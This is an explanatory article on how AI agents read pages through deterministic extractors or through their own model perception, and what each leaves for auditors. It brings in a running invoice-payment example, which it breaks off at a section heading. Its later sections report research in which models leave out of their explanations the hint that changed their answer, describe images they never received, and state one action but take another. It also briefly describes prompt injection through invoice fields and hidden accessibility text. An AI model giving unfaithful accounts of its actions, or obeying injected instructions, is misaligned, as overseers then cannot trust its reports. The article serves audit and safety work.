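# Deterministic extractors and model perception in AI agents: which can be audited, and at what cost

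## What it means for an agent to read through a tool or through a model

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It may operate a web browser, fill in forms, edit files or send payments. To do this, it needs the current state of the page, screen or document it is working on. Developers can supply that state through a deterministic extractor, which is fixed, versioned code that always turns the same captured page into the same structured fields, such as "total" and "due date". Or they can rely on model perception, in which the model interprets a screenshot or raw text itself. Many current products do some of both. When an agent makes a mistake, how it read the page largely determines what an investigator can reconstruct afterwards.

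### The agent loop

*Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs), meaning windows, buttons and forms. It represents one step of such an agent as *a*ₜ ~ π(*g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ), where *g* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ is the current observation, *m*ₜ is what the agent has kept in memory, and *a*ₜ is the next action. The policy, π, is in practice the model. The tilde means the action is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same goal, observation and memory can lead to different actions.

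In a working product, the loop runs between the model and an ordinary program. The documentation for Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which connects the company's Claude models to a browser, describes the steps. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of operations it may request, such as opening an address, reading the page, clicking or taking a screenshot. The model replies with one or more requests, and the program carries them out in order in a real browser and sends back the results. The model then makes further requests or answers the user in text. Engineers call the surrounding program, with its tools, instructions and memory, the harness. Because the harness assembles the model's input at every step, auditors have to get most of the information they can recover about that input from the harness.

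Suppose a company asks an agent to pay an invoice on a supplier's web portal, and the invoice shows a total of 1.250,00 euros. This is a realistic job for a browser agent. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists vendor portals among the systems that the model has no direct connection to but can reach through the browser. The agent observes the invoice page, decides how much to pay and to which account, and acts by filling in and submitting a payment form. The amount due is one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, written in a format common in continental Europe, where the point groups thousands and the comma marks decimals. Software that treats the point as a decimal mark may parse it as 1.25.

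### What auditability requires

If the agent pays 1.25 euros and the supplier complains, a reviewer needs to establish what input the agent received and why it acted as it did. Auditability is the reviewer's ability to do this afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international report, includes a similar principle, that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), which concerns a widely used open-source agent, adds two items that matter when an agent makes payments: the authority it used and the outside component that influenced the outcome.

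*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of determining whether the system complied with policy and who bears responsibility. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from evidence. Auditability is the property of the system that makes the other two possible. According to the paper, an auditor has to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper also proves that if the record omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from that record whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the record contains.

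Suppose the company in the invoice example requires a manager's approval for any invoice above 1,000 euros. A log of only the agent's actions would show a payment of 1.25 euros, which appears to need no approval. To discover the breach, the reviewer needs the invoice as the agent received it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a configuration, which can show what an agent could do, from a run record, which alone shows what it did. A configuration file that lists an invoice extractor therefore does not show that the figure in a given payment came from it. Showing that requires a record of the input itself. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built an auditing framework that logs the complete context the harness assembled before each model call, so that a researcher can inspect what the agent saw instead of inferring it from the final answer.

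### The chain from the world to an action

Five terms are enough to describe how the portal's invoice becomes a payment:

*s* → *x* → *o* = *E*(*x*) → *M*(*o*) → *a*

The world state *s* is the true situation at a given moment, including the supplier's own records. The capture *x* is the harness's frozen copy of it, such as a page snapshot, a screenshot or a downloaded file. *E* is a particular version of an extractor, and the observation *o* is its output, which the harness places in the model's input. *M*(*o*) covers both the model's reading of *o* and its decision. The harness then carries out the action *a*. The goal and memory from the earlier formula are also inputs to *M*, and a reviewer needs a record of them too, but their role is the same whichever way the agent reads the page.

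Capturing the environment loses information before any reading has begun. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents on real desktop software, models the task as a "partially observable" process because the agent gets a screenshot or a structured description, never the full state of the computer. The observation can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the moment the environment changes, the moment an observation becomes available, the moment the decision becomes final and the moment the application receives the action. In one of its tasks, the agent has to click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, clicks aimed at the position first observed always missed, while clicks aimed at an updated position always hit, although the model took equally long in both cases. Similarly, if a supplier corrects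 an invoice just after the capture, the payment will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly.

The step from *x* to *o* is different in kind because a reviewer can repeat it. Anyone who has the capture and the exact version of the extractor can run the code again and get the same observation. If the observation contains a total of 1250.00, the reviewer can find "1.250,00" in the capture, find the rule that converted it, and check the conversion. If a faulty rule produced 1.25 instead, the second run will also produce 1.25. Recomputing *o* therefore establishes where the figure came from, but not whether it is correct or whether the supplier's page deserved any trust.

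No such procedure exists for the reading inside *M*. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a design for agents built around an event log, acknowledges that the same prompt can yield different outputs. The design therefore stores every model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request, and during replay it returns the stored response when the same request recurs. This reproduces the model's response faithfully but doesn't show how the model got from the page to that response.

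A model that always gave the same output for the same input would remove only part of the difficulty. Its reading of a screenshot would still be merged into its decision, leaving no separate output to compare with the page, as there is with an extractor. If the agent wrongly pays 1.25 euros, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model misread the digits, applied the wrong number convention, or understood the amount and then typed it incorrectly. The model may have written a sentence about the total, which is useful evidence, but *M* produced that sentence too, and it may not describe the computation that led to the action.

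In model perception, *E* does almost nothing, though it may resize an image or truncate a text. The reviewer can still recompute *o* exactly but learns little from doing so, because *o* is almost the same as the capture and all of the interpretation happens in later steps.

### How much happens before the model

An agent that uses an extractor still depends on a model to interpret the output and act on it. Playwright, a browser-automation project, offers a server that gives language models a text outline of each page and advertises that no vision model is necessary. In the project's own example, the server turns a to-do list page into a few lines of text, one of which describes an input box and carries the tag e5. The model reads those lines, picks e5 and asks the server to type there. Code reliably matches the tag to the right box, but the model has to choose which tag to use. Likewise,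 an extractor may correctly deliver a subtotal of 1050.42 and a total of 1250.00, and the model may still enter the subtotal in the payment form instead of the total.

Developers therefore choose how much interpretation takes place before the model starts reading. The common forms of input range from very little to a great deal, as the table shows for the invoice.

| Input | What the model receives | What it still has to work out |
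|---|---|---|
| Typed programming interface | Named fields with declared types: amount 1250.00, currency EUR | Which invoice to pay, and whether to pay it |
| Accessibility tree | Interface elements with roles, names and states, including the text "1.250,00" | The number convention, and which figure is the amount due |
| DOM (Document Object Model) | The browser's full tree of page elements, with nesting and attributes | The same, plus which elements matter |
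| Text from character recognition | Characters and usually their positions | Which label belongs to which figure, and whether the characters are right |
| Marked screenshot | An image with numbered controls | All text and layout, though not the location of the controls |
| Raw screenshot | An image | Text, layout, controls and their positions |
| Raw text | An unprocessed string, such as the body of an email | Where the fields begin and end, and what each one means |

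At the top end, the website's owner has done the interpreting. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, describes WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a site declare explicit operations for agents to call. Most portals don't offer this, so harnesses fall back on structures that browsers and operating systems already produce, such as the accessibility trees used by screen readers and other assistive technology. These trees are far more compact than page code. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single weight field takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree.

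Screenshots show an agent what an interface looks like but little of its structure. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a tool layer for desktop agents, notes that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to a button that is currently enabled. *SCUBA* (2025), a test built on Salesforce's business software, restores a little structure by pairing a screenshot that has numbered marks with a numbered text list of the page's elements. However, the same number can refer to different elements each time a page loads, according to *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026). A log entry such as "click 21" is therefore useless without the list from that page load.

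A high place on the spectrum does not make an input more complete or accurate. If the portal draws its invoice on a canvas, a page area that code draws as an image, the accessibility tree may omit the total even though the screenshot shows it. Liu and colleagues warn that real accessibility trees can be incomplete, stale or misleading. Character recognition is hard to place on the spectrum because the software is usually a trained model, even where a fixed version returns the same text every time.

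All of these inputs can carry hostile content. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker only needs to put content where the agent will come across it, such as the comment field of an invoice, and doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent.

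### From text to screenshots to both

Automation of graphical interfaces is older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) traces rule-based scripts back to the 1990s and notes that a shifted button or a renamed field could break them. World of Bits (2017) and MiniWoB++ (2018) were early attempts to train small neural networks on web tasks by trial and error, mostly on synthetic pages.

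Language models were first used in this field to read text. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page and some other details, and replied with a command such as a search, a click on a link or a quotation. Each step started with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. This was close to ideal for an auditor, because a file of those summaries would have contained everything that code had passed to the model about the page and the run so far.

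The approach had limits on the open web. Long pages did not fit into the model's input, and simplifying them removed the layout, according to *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026). *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) adds that developers had to adapt the interfaces by hand for each application. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, offered a way round both problems. Their early weakness was grounding, which means matching an intended target to a particular element or screen position. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4V completed half of the tasks on live websites when the researchers supplied perfect grounding, and the best automatic methods fell 20 to 25 per cent short of that standard. In October 2024 the software developer Simon Willison highlighted the new ability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5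 Sonnet to return the coordinates of a point to click on a screenshot, which he said earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do reliably. Agents that worked from pixels alone soon became a main line of research.

Current tools give agents both kinds of input. OpenAI offers developers one toolset for screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and another for page text and controls. Anthropic combines both in a single toolset and recommends element references wherever a page has a usable accessibility tree, with screen coordinates as a fallback for canvases, embedded video and similar content. The model switches between them as the page requires. The agent in the invoice example might take the total from the tree and find the "Pay" button in a screenshot. A reviewer could recheck the extraction of the total by running code, but would have no equivalent check on how the model found the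 button.

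## How deterministic extractors turn a page, screen or document into structured data

In the invoice example, the total that the agent reads from the accessibility tree has already passed through several layers of code. Each layer applies rules about what counts as a control, a label or visible text. To recompute the observation, a reviewer needs to know those rules.

### From page code to the accessibility tree

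A web server sends HTML, the code that describes a page. The browser parses it into the DOM, which can differ from the HTML. The parser adds elements missing from the HTML, such as the body of a table, and scripts then insert, change and remove others. Yutori's *The bitter lesson for web agents*, a blog post by a company that builds such agents, describes a basketball page on nba.com whose HTML arrives with an empty placeholder for the score, which a script fetches a couple of hundred milliseconds later. Extractors therefore usually read the DOM after the page has loaded rather than the original HTML.

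The browser builds the accessibility tree from the DOM, following rules published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. Suppose the supplier's invoice page contains this code:

```html
<table>
  <tr><th scope="row">Total</th><td>1.250,00 €</td></tr>
</table>
<button aria-label="Pay invoice 2041">Pay</button>
```

The browser turns it into a small tree, in which three nodes matter for the payment:

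| Element | Role | Name | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<th>` | row header | Total | none |
| `<td>` | cell | 1.250,00 € | none |
| `<button>` | button | Pay invoice 2041 | enabled, focusable |

The role normally follows from the type of element. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2022) defines how browsers report the role, state and properties of HTML elements. If a developer builds the button from a `<div>`, a generic container, the tree does not list it as a button unless the developer adds `role="button"`. States come from attributes such as `disabled` and from user actions such as ticking a box.

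Names take more work. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft, gives the procedure. In outline, the browser goes down the following list and takes the first source that yields any text:

1. other elements on the page that the developer has listed in an `aria-labelledby` attribute;
2. an `aria-label` attribute on the element itself;
3. HTML's own labels, such as the label of a form field or the alternative text of an image;
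4. the text inside the element, if its role allows this, as it does for buttons and cells;
5. the tooltip.

The attributes that begin with "aria" belong to Accessible Rich Internet Applications (ARIA), a vocabulary developers use to describe a page to assistive technology. Because `aria-label` ranks above the element's own text, the button's name is "Pay invoice 2041", and the visible word "Pay" is ignored. This is useful on a page that lists ten invoices, each with a "Pay" button, because a blind user needs to tell the buttons apart. But the procedure doesn't check the label against the visible text. If the developer copies the button to another invoice and forgets to change the label, the tree will contain the wrong invoice number, and the error won't be visible on the screen.

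Some developers now also write these labels for AI agents. At a June 2026 meeting of W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, a member said people were putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes, according to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026).

The W3C rules also define "hidden" in a way that differs from what a person can see. Browsers leave out elements that the page's styling removes from display or that the developer has marked `aria-hidden`. They keep text that is fully transparent, off the edge of the screen or behind another object, and this text can supply the name of a visible control. A label reference can also bring in text from an element that is otherwise hidden. The tree can therefore contain text that no user sees, and attackers can put instructions in it.

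Styling can add text too. If the supplier's stylesheet places the euro sign after the figure, the sign is absent from the DOM's text, but the browser has to include it when it computes the cell's name. Two correct extractors, one reading the DOM and the other the accessibility tree, would return different strings from the same page. The W3C draft also leaves open when browsers should join neighbouring pieces of text with a space, which the working group has been discussing since January 2024. This matters for prices because designers often put the cents in a separate, smaller element. If "1.250" and ",00" come out with a space between them, a number parser that stops at the space will lose the cents and perhaps misread the rest.

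### Desktop and mobile equivalents

Browsers pass their accessibility trees to the operating system, which makes them available to screen readers and other programs. Rocket Validator's *Browser Accessibility API Mapping* lists the interfaces for this as UI Automation on Windows, NSAccessibility on macOS and ATK/AT-SPI on Linux. Native applications use the same interfaces without any HTML. The developer's UI toolkit supplies most of the roles, and the developer adds missing labels. On Android, a program reads other apps' screens by running as an accessibility service, which the user has to authorise.

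The Pay button of a native invoicing app would look roughly like this on three systems:

| System | Kind of element | Label | Way to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows UI Automation | control type Button | Name: "Pay" | Invoke pattern |
| macOS Accessibility | role AXButton | AXTitle: "Pay" | AXPress action |
| Android accessibility service | class android.widget.Button | text: "Pay" | click action |

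The differences go beyond vocabulary. On macOS, static text such as the total normally sits in the element's value instead of its title, so an extractor that collects only titles would return the button and miss the amount. Roles can also lose precision when browsers map them to a platform's interface. The web has a role for the abstract of a publication, but one of the Windows interfaces has no equivalent. W3C's *Digital Publishing Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* therefore specifies that browsers report a plain section there and keep the original role in an extra attribute, which an extractor has to read to recover the distinction.

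Developers who support several systems end up writing a separate extractor for each. In *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026) propose a single server that would convert each system's accessibility tree into a common format, using a generic role and a hint where no exact match exists. They have not built it, and they note that it could not repair unlabelled buttons or speed up a slow native interface. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers six platforms and can supply agents with accessibility trees. Its main experiments used only screenshots because these were available everywhere, while the trees varied by platform and application and were sometimes incomplete or missing.

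### Filtering the tree

A complete page is usually too large to send to a model at every step. Yutori measured the DOMs of 250 pages its agents had visited and found a median of about 83,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). One page had more than 960,000. Accessibility trees are smaller, but harnesses often have to shorten them too.

The crudest method is to cut the text off at a fixed length. Ramineni and colleagues describe an earlier web agent that did this with accessibility trees. On an invoice with two hundred lines, the total is likely to be at the bottom, where this rule would remove it every time. They propose letting the agent request part of the tree, such as everything within three levels of a given node, or search it for a role or name. The model then chooses what to read, so a reviewer needs the requests as well as the replies.

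Many harnesses filter by function instead and keep the elements a user can operate. The browser offers no direct test for this. A script can attach a click handler to an element, or to a container several levels above it, without changing the element's attributes. Extractors therefore look for indirect evidence. Yutori lists four tests from a commonly used library, and each depends on an assumption about how people build websites.

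| Test | Assumption | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tag is `<button>`, `<a>` or similar | Developers use tags for their intended purpose | Some buttons are styled `<span>` or `<div>` elements |
| The element has an `onclick` or `tabindex` attribute | Handlers and keyboard focus appear in the page code | Scripts attach handlers elsewhere; `tabindex` can also mark a scrolling area |
| The element has an interactive ARIA role | The author's description matches the behaviour | The role does not make the element do anything |
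| The mouse pointer becomes a hand over it | Styling marks what users can click | Every element inside a clickable card can inherit the style |

An "Export BibTeX Citation" button on a preprint server failed all four tests. It was a `<span>` with no click attribute and no role, and its hand-pointer style applied only while the mouse was over it. A maintainer could add a fifth test to catch it, but that would also change the output for other pages, including some the extractor had handled well.

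Different rules can also treat the same element differently. The W3C procedure keeps a button that lies behind another object, whereas Kulikowski and More warn web developers that an agent's visual analysis may discard covered elements, even when the layer on top is transparent. They also advise making controls larger than 8 square pixels, because smaller ones may be filtered out. People chose these rules and thresholds, and the code applies them the same way every time.

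A filter that keeps only interactive controls can work as designed and still be wrong for a company paying an invoice. It will keep the Pay button but drop the total, because the total is not interactive.

### Interfaces that a site declares for itself

Even a complete tree describes controls and text but does not identify which figure is the amount due. Zhao (2025) argued in *Browser for Agent to Access Web Context*, a presentation from Microsoft's Edge team, that sites should therefore offer agents functions to call and developers should keep vision models and browser automation as a fallback.

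The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, already lets outside software supply structured data to an agent's harness. An MCP server publishes resources (data the client can read) and tools (functions it can call). The supplier's accounting system might offer a `get_invoice` tool that takes an invoice number and returns the amount (1250.00), the currency (EUR) and a due date. The supplier's programmers have chosen the number format and whether to return the subtotal or the total, so the model doesn't have to.

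WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an AI agent. It runs inside the browser and leaves out server-side concepts such as resources (InfoQ, 2026). A script on the page registers each tool with a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the permitted inputs, and a function to run. In a demonstration in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a booking page registers a tool named `bookSlot` that requires a date, a time, a name and an email address. The agent sends "2026-05-19" as the date and "14:00" as the time, and the page's own code makes the booking, so the agent doesn't have to find the date in a calendar. The browser handles communication with the agent and translates the tools into MCP's format (Brosset, 2026). Developers can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool by adding a few attributes.

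The schema constrains what the agent sends more than what it reads. A spring 2026 draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, contains a schema for inputs but lets the function return any value. It also lets a site mark a tool as read-only, but this is the site's own statement about its code. The model also reads the tool's description, which comes from the site and which an attacker may have written.

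A typed interface is also not a deterministic extractor in itself. When the agent calls `get_invoice`, the supplier's current code runs against live data, and a reviewer will not have the code or the database as they were at that moment. The harness can store the tool's definition, the arguments and the raw response. The stored response then serves as the capture, and a reviewer can recompute any conversion the harness applied to it, but the record does not show how the supplier produced the response.

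As of early November 2026, WebMCP was still experimental. The specification comes from a community group and is not on W3C's standards track. Google opened an origin trial, a time-limited test on websites that sign up, with Chrome 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial to end with version 156 and the feature to ship in 157. Chrome 157 was due on 3 November, but on 5 November the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed the feature as a trial in both Chrome and Edge. Microsoft's trial page, also titled *WebMCP*, gave 17 November as the expiry date for the Edge trial. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the feature also works in ChatGPT's built-in browser.

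Other browser makers have not committed to WebMCP. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* records Safari's opposition on grounds including privacy, security and duplication of existing features, and Mozilla was negotiating changes in October. W3C TAG published interim comments on 26 October without reaching a consensus. The group worried that WebMCP would create a description of each page only for agents, which human users and screen readers might be unable to access.

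The trial has also shown that developers prefer registering tools by script to annotating forms. In August Dominic Farolino of Google told the group that developers had registered tools about 172 million times by script and roughly 20,000 times through annotated forms. These figures count registrations, not websites. The difference matters for auditing because a reviewer can find form annotations in the code of a saved page, but a tool registered by script may leave no trace there, so the harness has to log the list of tools separately.

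### Documents, filings, logs and code

Suppliers also send invoices as PDF files. A PDF page consists of drawing instructions and need not contain paragraphs or tables. One instruction may place "Total" near the left margin and another "1.250,00" near the right margin at the same height. The extractor uses mappings in the file to convert each font code to a character, then groups characters into words and lines by their positions. It needs one rule for how wide a gap must be to count as a space and another for how far apart two items can be and still belong to the same line. Some PDFs also include structure tags, which play a similar role to the accessibility tree.

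A scanned invoice has no text layer unless an earlier program recognised the characters and stored them invisibly behind the image. An extractor returns that layer exactly as stored, including any misread digits. The extraction is deterministic even if the character recognition was not.

Some formats avoid the problem by carrying the data separately. Factur-X, a Franco-German standard for electronic invoices, attaches a file of named fields to the PDF that people read. Payment software can then read the amount from a field, but it relies on the attached file matching the visible page.

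Financial regulators in the United States and the European Union require many companies to label figures in their published reports using XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which links each figure to a company, a reporting period, a unit and a defined concept such as revenue. Inline XBRL puts these labels in an ordinary web document, along with instructions for converting the displayed text into numbers. One standard instruction specifies that the comma is the decimal mark, so "1.250,00" always becomes 1250.00. Another gives the scale, which distinguishes 1,250 euros from 1,250 million euros. However, the company chooses the concept and the scale, and if either is wrong, the extracted data will be wrong too.

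A log parser uses patterns to split each line into fields, which might be a time, a severity level and a message. Its author has to decide whether to discard lines that don't fit, such as the continuation of an error report, keep them unparsed or attach them to the previous entry. A code parser uses the language's grammar to build a tree of functions, calls and expressions. An agent that searches this tree for calls to `pay_invoice` gets only calls, whereas a plain text search would also return comments that mention the name. The grammar has to match the language version, since `print total` is valid in Python 2 and an error in Python 3.

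### The conditions for determinism

An extractor's output *o* depends on the capture *x*, the version of the code *v* and its configuration *c*, so a more accurate formula is *o* = *E*(*x*; *v*, *c*). A reviewer can expect the same observation only if all three inputs match the original run and the code uses no other input.

The capture has to stay unchanged and include everything the extractor needs. The HTML alone is not enough to recompute accessible names, because the browser also needs the styling to determine which elements are hidden and what text the stylesheet adds. If the harness saves the finished accessibility tree instead, a reviewer can repeat the filtering but can't check how the browser computed the names. A page that changes during extraction can also produce a mixture of two states, so the harness should capture the page first and extract from the copy.

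The version includes every component that affects the output. For a web page, these include the extraction library and the browser, and browsers tend to update automatically. An update could, for example, change how the browser handles spaces in accessible names, where the rule is unsettled, even if the extractor's own code stays the same.

Configuration includes the length limit, the browser window size and the number format. The same code may read "1.250,00" as 1250.00 on a machine with German settings and as 1.25 on one with American settings. The system clock and the network can also be inputs. An extractor uses the clock when it adds "due in three days" to its output, and the network when it looks up an exchange rate. The harness needs to store such values with the capture or keep them out of the extraction step.

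The last condition is that no part of the extractor is a learned model, which rules out most character recognition. A company can still make character recognition software largely repeatable by keeping the image, network weights, settings and hardware the same. This is harder with a hosted service, because the provider can replace the model without changing the service's address.

Besides repeating the extraction, a reviewer who has traced a wrong amount to a conversion rule can predict which other invoices the rule will affect. When a neural network misreads "1.250,00" as "1.260,00", its weights contain no comparable rule to inspect. The harness can store the recognised text and the model version with the image. A reviewer can then recompute every later step by running code, but has to check the digits against the invoice by eye.

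## How a model reads pixels and raw text for itself

When an agent works from a screenshot, the harness sends a picture of the invoice page to a vision-language model, which reads the page internally and replies with an action such as a click. No separate step produces the text "1.250,00". Ordinary code prepares the image beforehand and converts the model's coordinates into a screen position afterwards, and a reviewer can recompute both steps.

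### From screenshot to click

Suppose the supplier's portal fills a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The total is in small type, with digits 8 pixels wide and 10 high. The decimal point and the comma are each 4 pixels wide, so the whole label is 56 pixels wide. It starts 1,500 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 705 from the top.

The image first has to fit the model's size limits. Claude models process images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. Versions from Claude 4.7 onwards accept up to 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, the screenshot needs 69 columns and 39 rows of patches (both rounded up), or 2,691 patches in all, so a current model such as Claude Opus 5.5 receives it at full size.

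Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, accepts only 1,568 patches, so the same screenshot shrinks to 1456 by 819 pixels. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra keeps a screenshot of this size intact by default, but shrinks it to fit within 512 by 512 pixels if the developer selects "low" detail.

| Model and setting | Image the model works from | Size of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1920 × 1080 | 56 × 10 pixels |
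| GPT-6 Astra, default detail | 1920 × 1080 | 56 × 10 pixels |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1456 × 819 | about 42 × 8 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | about 15 × 3 pixels |

At low detail, a comma two pixels wide on the screen shrinks to about half a pixel, so the model may have to guess where the decimals begin.

The harness may shrink the image too. Sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its desktop toolset, would reduce this screenshot to 1429 by 804 pixels, although Opus 5.5 would accept the original. An auditor needs the copy that the harness sent, because a total that is easy to read in the full-size screenshot may have been too blurred to read in that copy. If the provider shrinks the image, the auditor has to work out the reduced size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code for this and describes a setting that makes a request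 fail if the image would need shrinking. PDFs are harder to check, because Anthropic's servers turn the pages into images at dimensions the developer doesn't control.

The model then divides the image into patches. Two vertical boundaries in the full-size image fall 1,512 and 1,540 pixels from the left, so one patch contains "1.", the next "250,", and the third "00". If the layout shifted the label five pixels to the right, the same boundaries would cut through two digits.

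Usually, a neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors (long lists of numbers). The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for the patch showing "250," also reflects what is next to it. The language model then processes these vectors with the text of the task, "Pay invoice 2041", and the history of the run. Training determined all of these computations, and none has to produce a field called "total".

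Finally, the model writes its reply one token at a time, including the digits of any coordinates. If the centre of the Pay button is at (1500, 780), a model that received the full-size image should request a click near that point. A model that received the 1456 by 819 copy should return about (1138, 592), and the harness has to multiply both numbers by 1920/1456 to convert them to screen coordinates. Without this step, the click will land more than 360 pixels too far left. If the developer assumes that the image shrank to the maximum width of 1,568 pixels, the harness will use the wrong factor and the click will still miss by more than 100 pixels. A reviewer can find such mistakes by redoing the arithmetic.

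In Anthropic's desktop toolset, the model can also use a zoom operation that returns part of the screen at full resolution. If the log contains a zoom request for the area around the total, the reviewer knows the model received a larger picture of it before paying.

### Target, position and confirmation

A click request gives a position but doesn't name the target. If the agent clicks 20 pixels below the Pay button, it may have chosen the button but located it incorrectly, which would be a grounding failure, or it may have wrongly chosen the link underneath.

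*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of screenshot agents into four types, two of which correspond roughly to this distinction. In its examples, an agent that misreads the screen enters a formula in the "Total Hours" column of a spreadsheet instead of "Total Earned", and an agent that makes a grounding error picks the right menu item but clicks slightly beside it. A language model labelled the failures and could choose "grounding error" only if the written reasoning showed that the agent had the correct target in mind. In a log of clicks without reasoning, the two types could look the same.

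It is just as hard to isolate how the model confirms that an action worked. Liu and colleagues argue that control by screenshot combines the decisions about which object to act on, which mouse or keyboard action to use, and what would show that it worked. A harness with access to the accessibility tree can check in code whether a box is now ticked. A screenshot agent gets another screenshot and interprets it with the same model. Its conclusion may be visible only in its next action. For example, if it moves on to the next invoice, it has apparently judged the payment complete.

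Anthropic warns that Claude may assume an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after each step. When Claude requests several actions at once, such as clicking in the amount field, typing the amount and taking a screenshot, the typing happens before Claude sees whether the click reached the right field.

### Why a description is weak evidence

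The model's internal vectors contain information about the invoice, but a reviewer can't read them, and commercial providers don't normally return them. A readable account of what the model saw exists only if the model writes one. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* that some phone agents go straight from the screenshot to an action without writing one. Other agents write an explanation, but the harness discards it. In the web agents that Han and colleagues describe, the software keeps only a command such as "Click [21]" from the reply. The Claude models that support the current desktop toolset omit their reasoning text by default, and developers who ask for it get a summary.

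A developer can instruct the model to write down the total before it pays, so that a reviewer can compare that figure with the stored screenshot. A mismatch clearly indicates a problem, but a match is less informative, because the model could have produced the figure without reading it from the screenshot.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can describe images they never received. The researchers asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since replaced by newer versions), about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time, inventing things such as number plates and expiry dates. The researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images. If an upload fails, an agent could therefore report a plausible total for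 an invoice it never received. A reviewer can rule this out by checking that the request contained the image.

It is harder to establish whether a model used an image it did receive. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations mention what changed their answers. They showed models pictures of coloured polygons and asked multiple-choice questions, such as what colour the eight-sided shape was. They then added marks to the pictures indicating that a wrong option was correct, leaving the shapes and questions unchanged. Their main comparison used 50 scenes for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had answered correctly without the marks.

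With the marks present, the model chose the endorsed wrong answer in 44 of the 50 scenes. In 40 of those 44, its explanation didn't mention the marks. In the researchers' example, a purple polygon stays purple throughout, but the model reports that it is red. A reader with only the explanation would think the model had misjudged a colour and would have no reason to suspect the marks.

The researchers then added a written hint favouring the same wrong answer, and the model chose that answer in 49 scenes. Most of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint, eight mentioned the marks in the image, and six mentioned neither. The researchers also asked the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any hints. On 40 comparable scenes, this reduced the number of wrong answers with no acknowledgement from six to zero but did not improve accuracy, and the model still gave the wrong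 answer the hint favoured 39 times.

This is strong evidence that an explanation can leave out the thing that changed the answer, but not that every model does so equally often. The pictures were artificial, and Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes. The experiment also can't show whether a model failed to register the marks or registered them without reporting them. Earlier work supports the general pattern. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that models mentioned influences in images less often than influences in text. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned both kinds more often than other models did, but they still mentioned influences in images less often than those in text.

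A model can also describe its input accurately and still take the wrong action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compared phone agents' written reasoning with their actions. They used a separate model to infer which action the reasoning implied, and checked a sample of its judgements against those of human annotators. In more than 10 per cent of steps, even the largest agents, with 72 billion parameters, gave reasoning that implied the correct action but then did something else. Agents also sometimes took the correct action after reasoning that implied a different one. The researchers attribute some of these cases to shortcuts learned in training. An agent that logs the total as 1,250.00 may therefore have typed something else into the payment form, and the harness has to record the typed text separately.

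### Long pages and files

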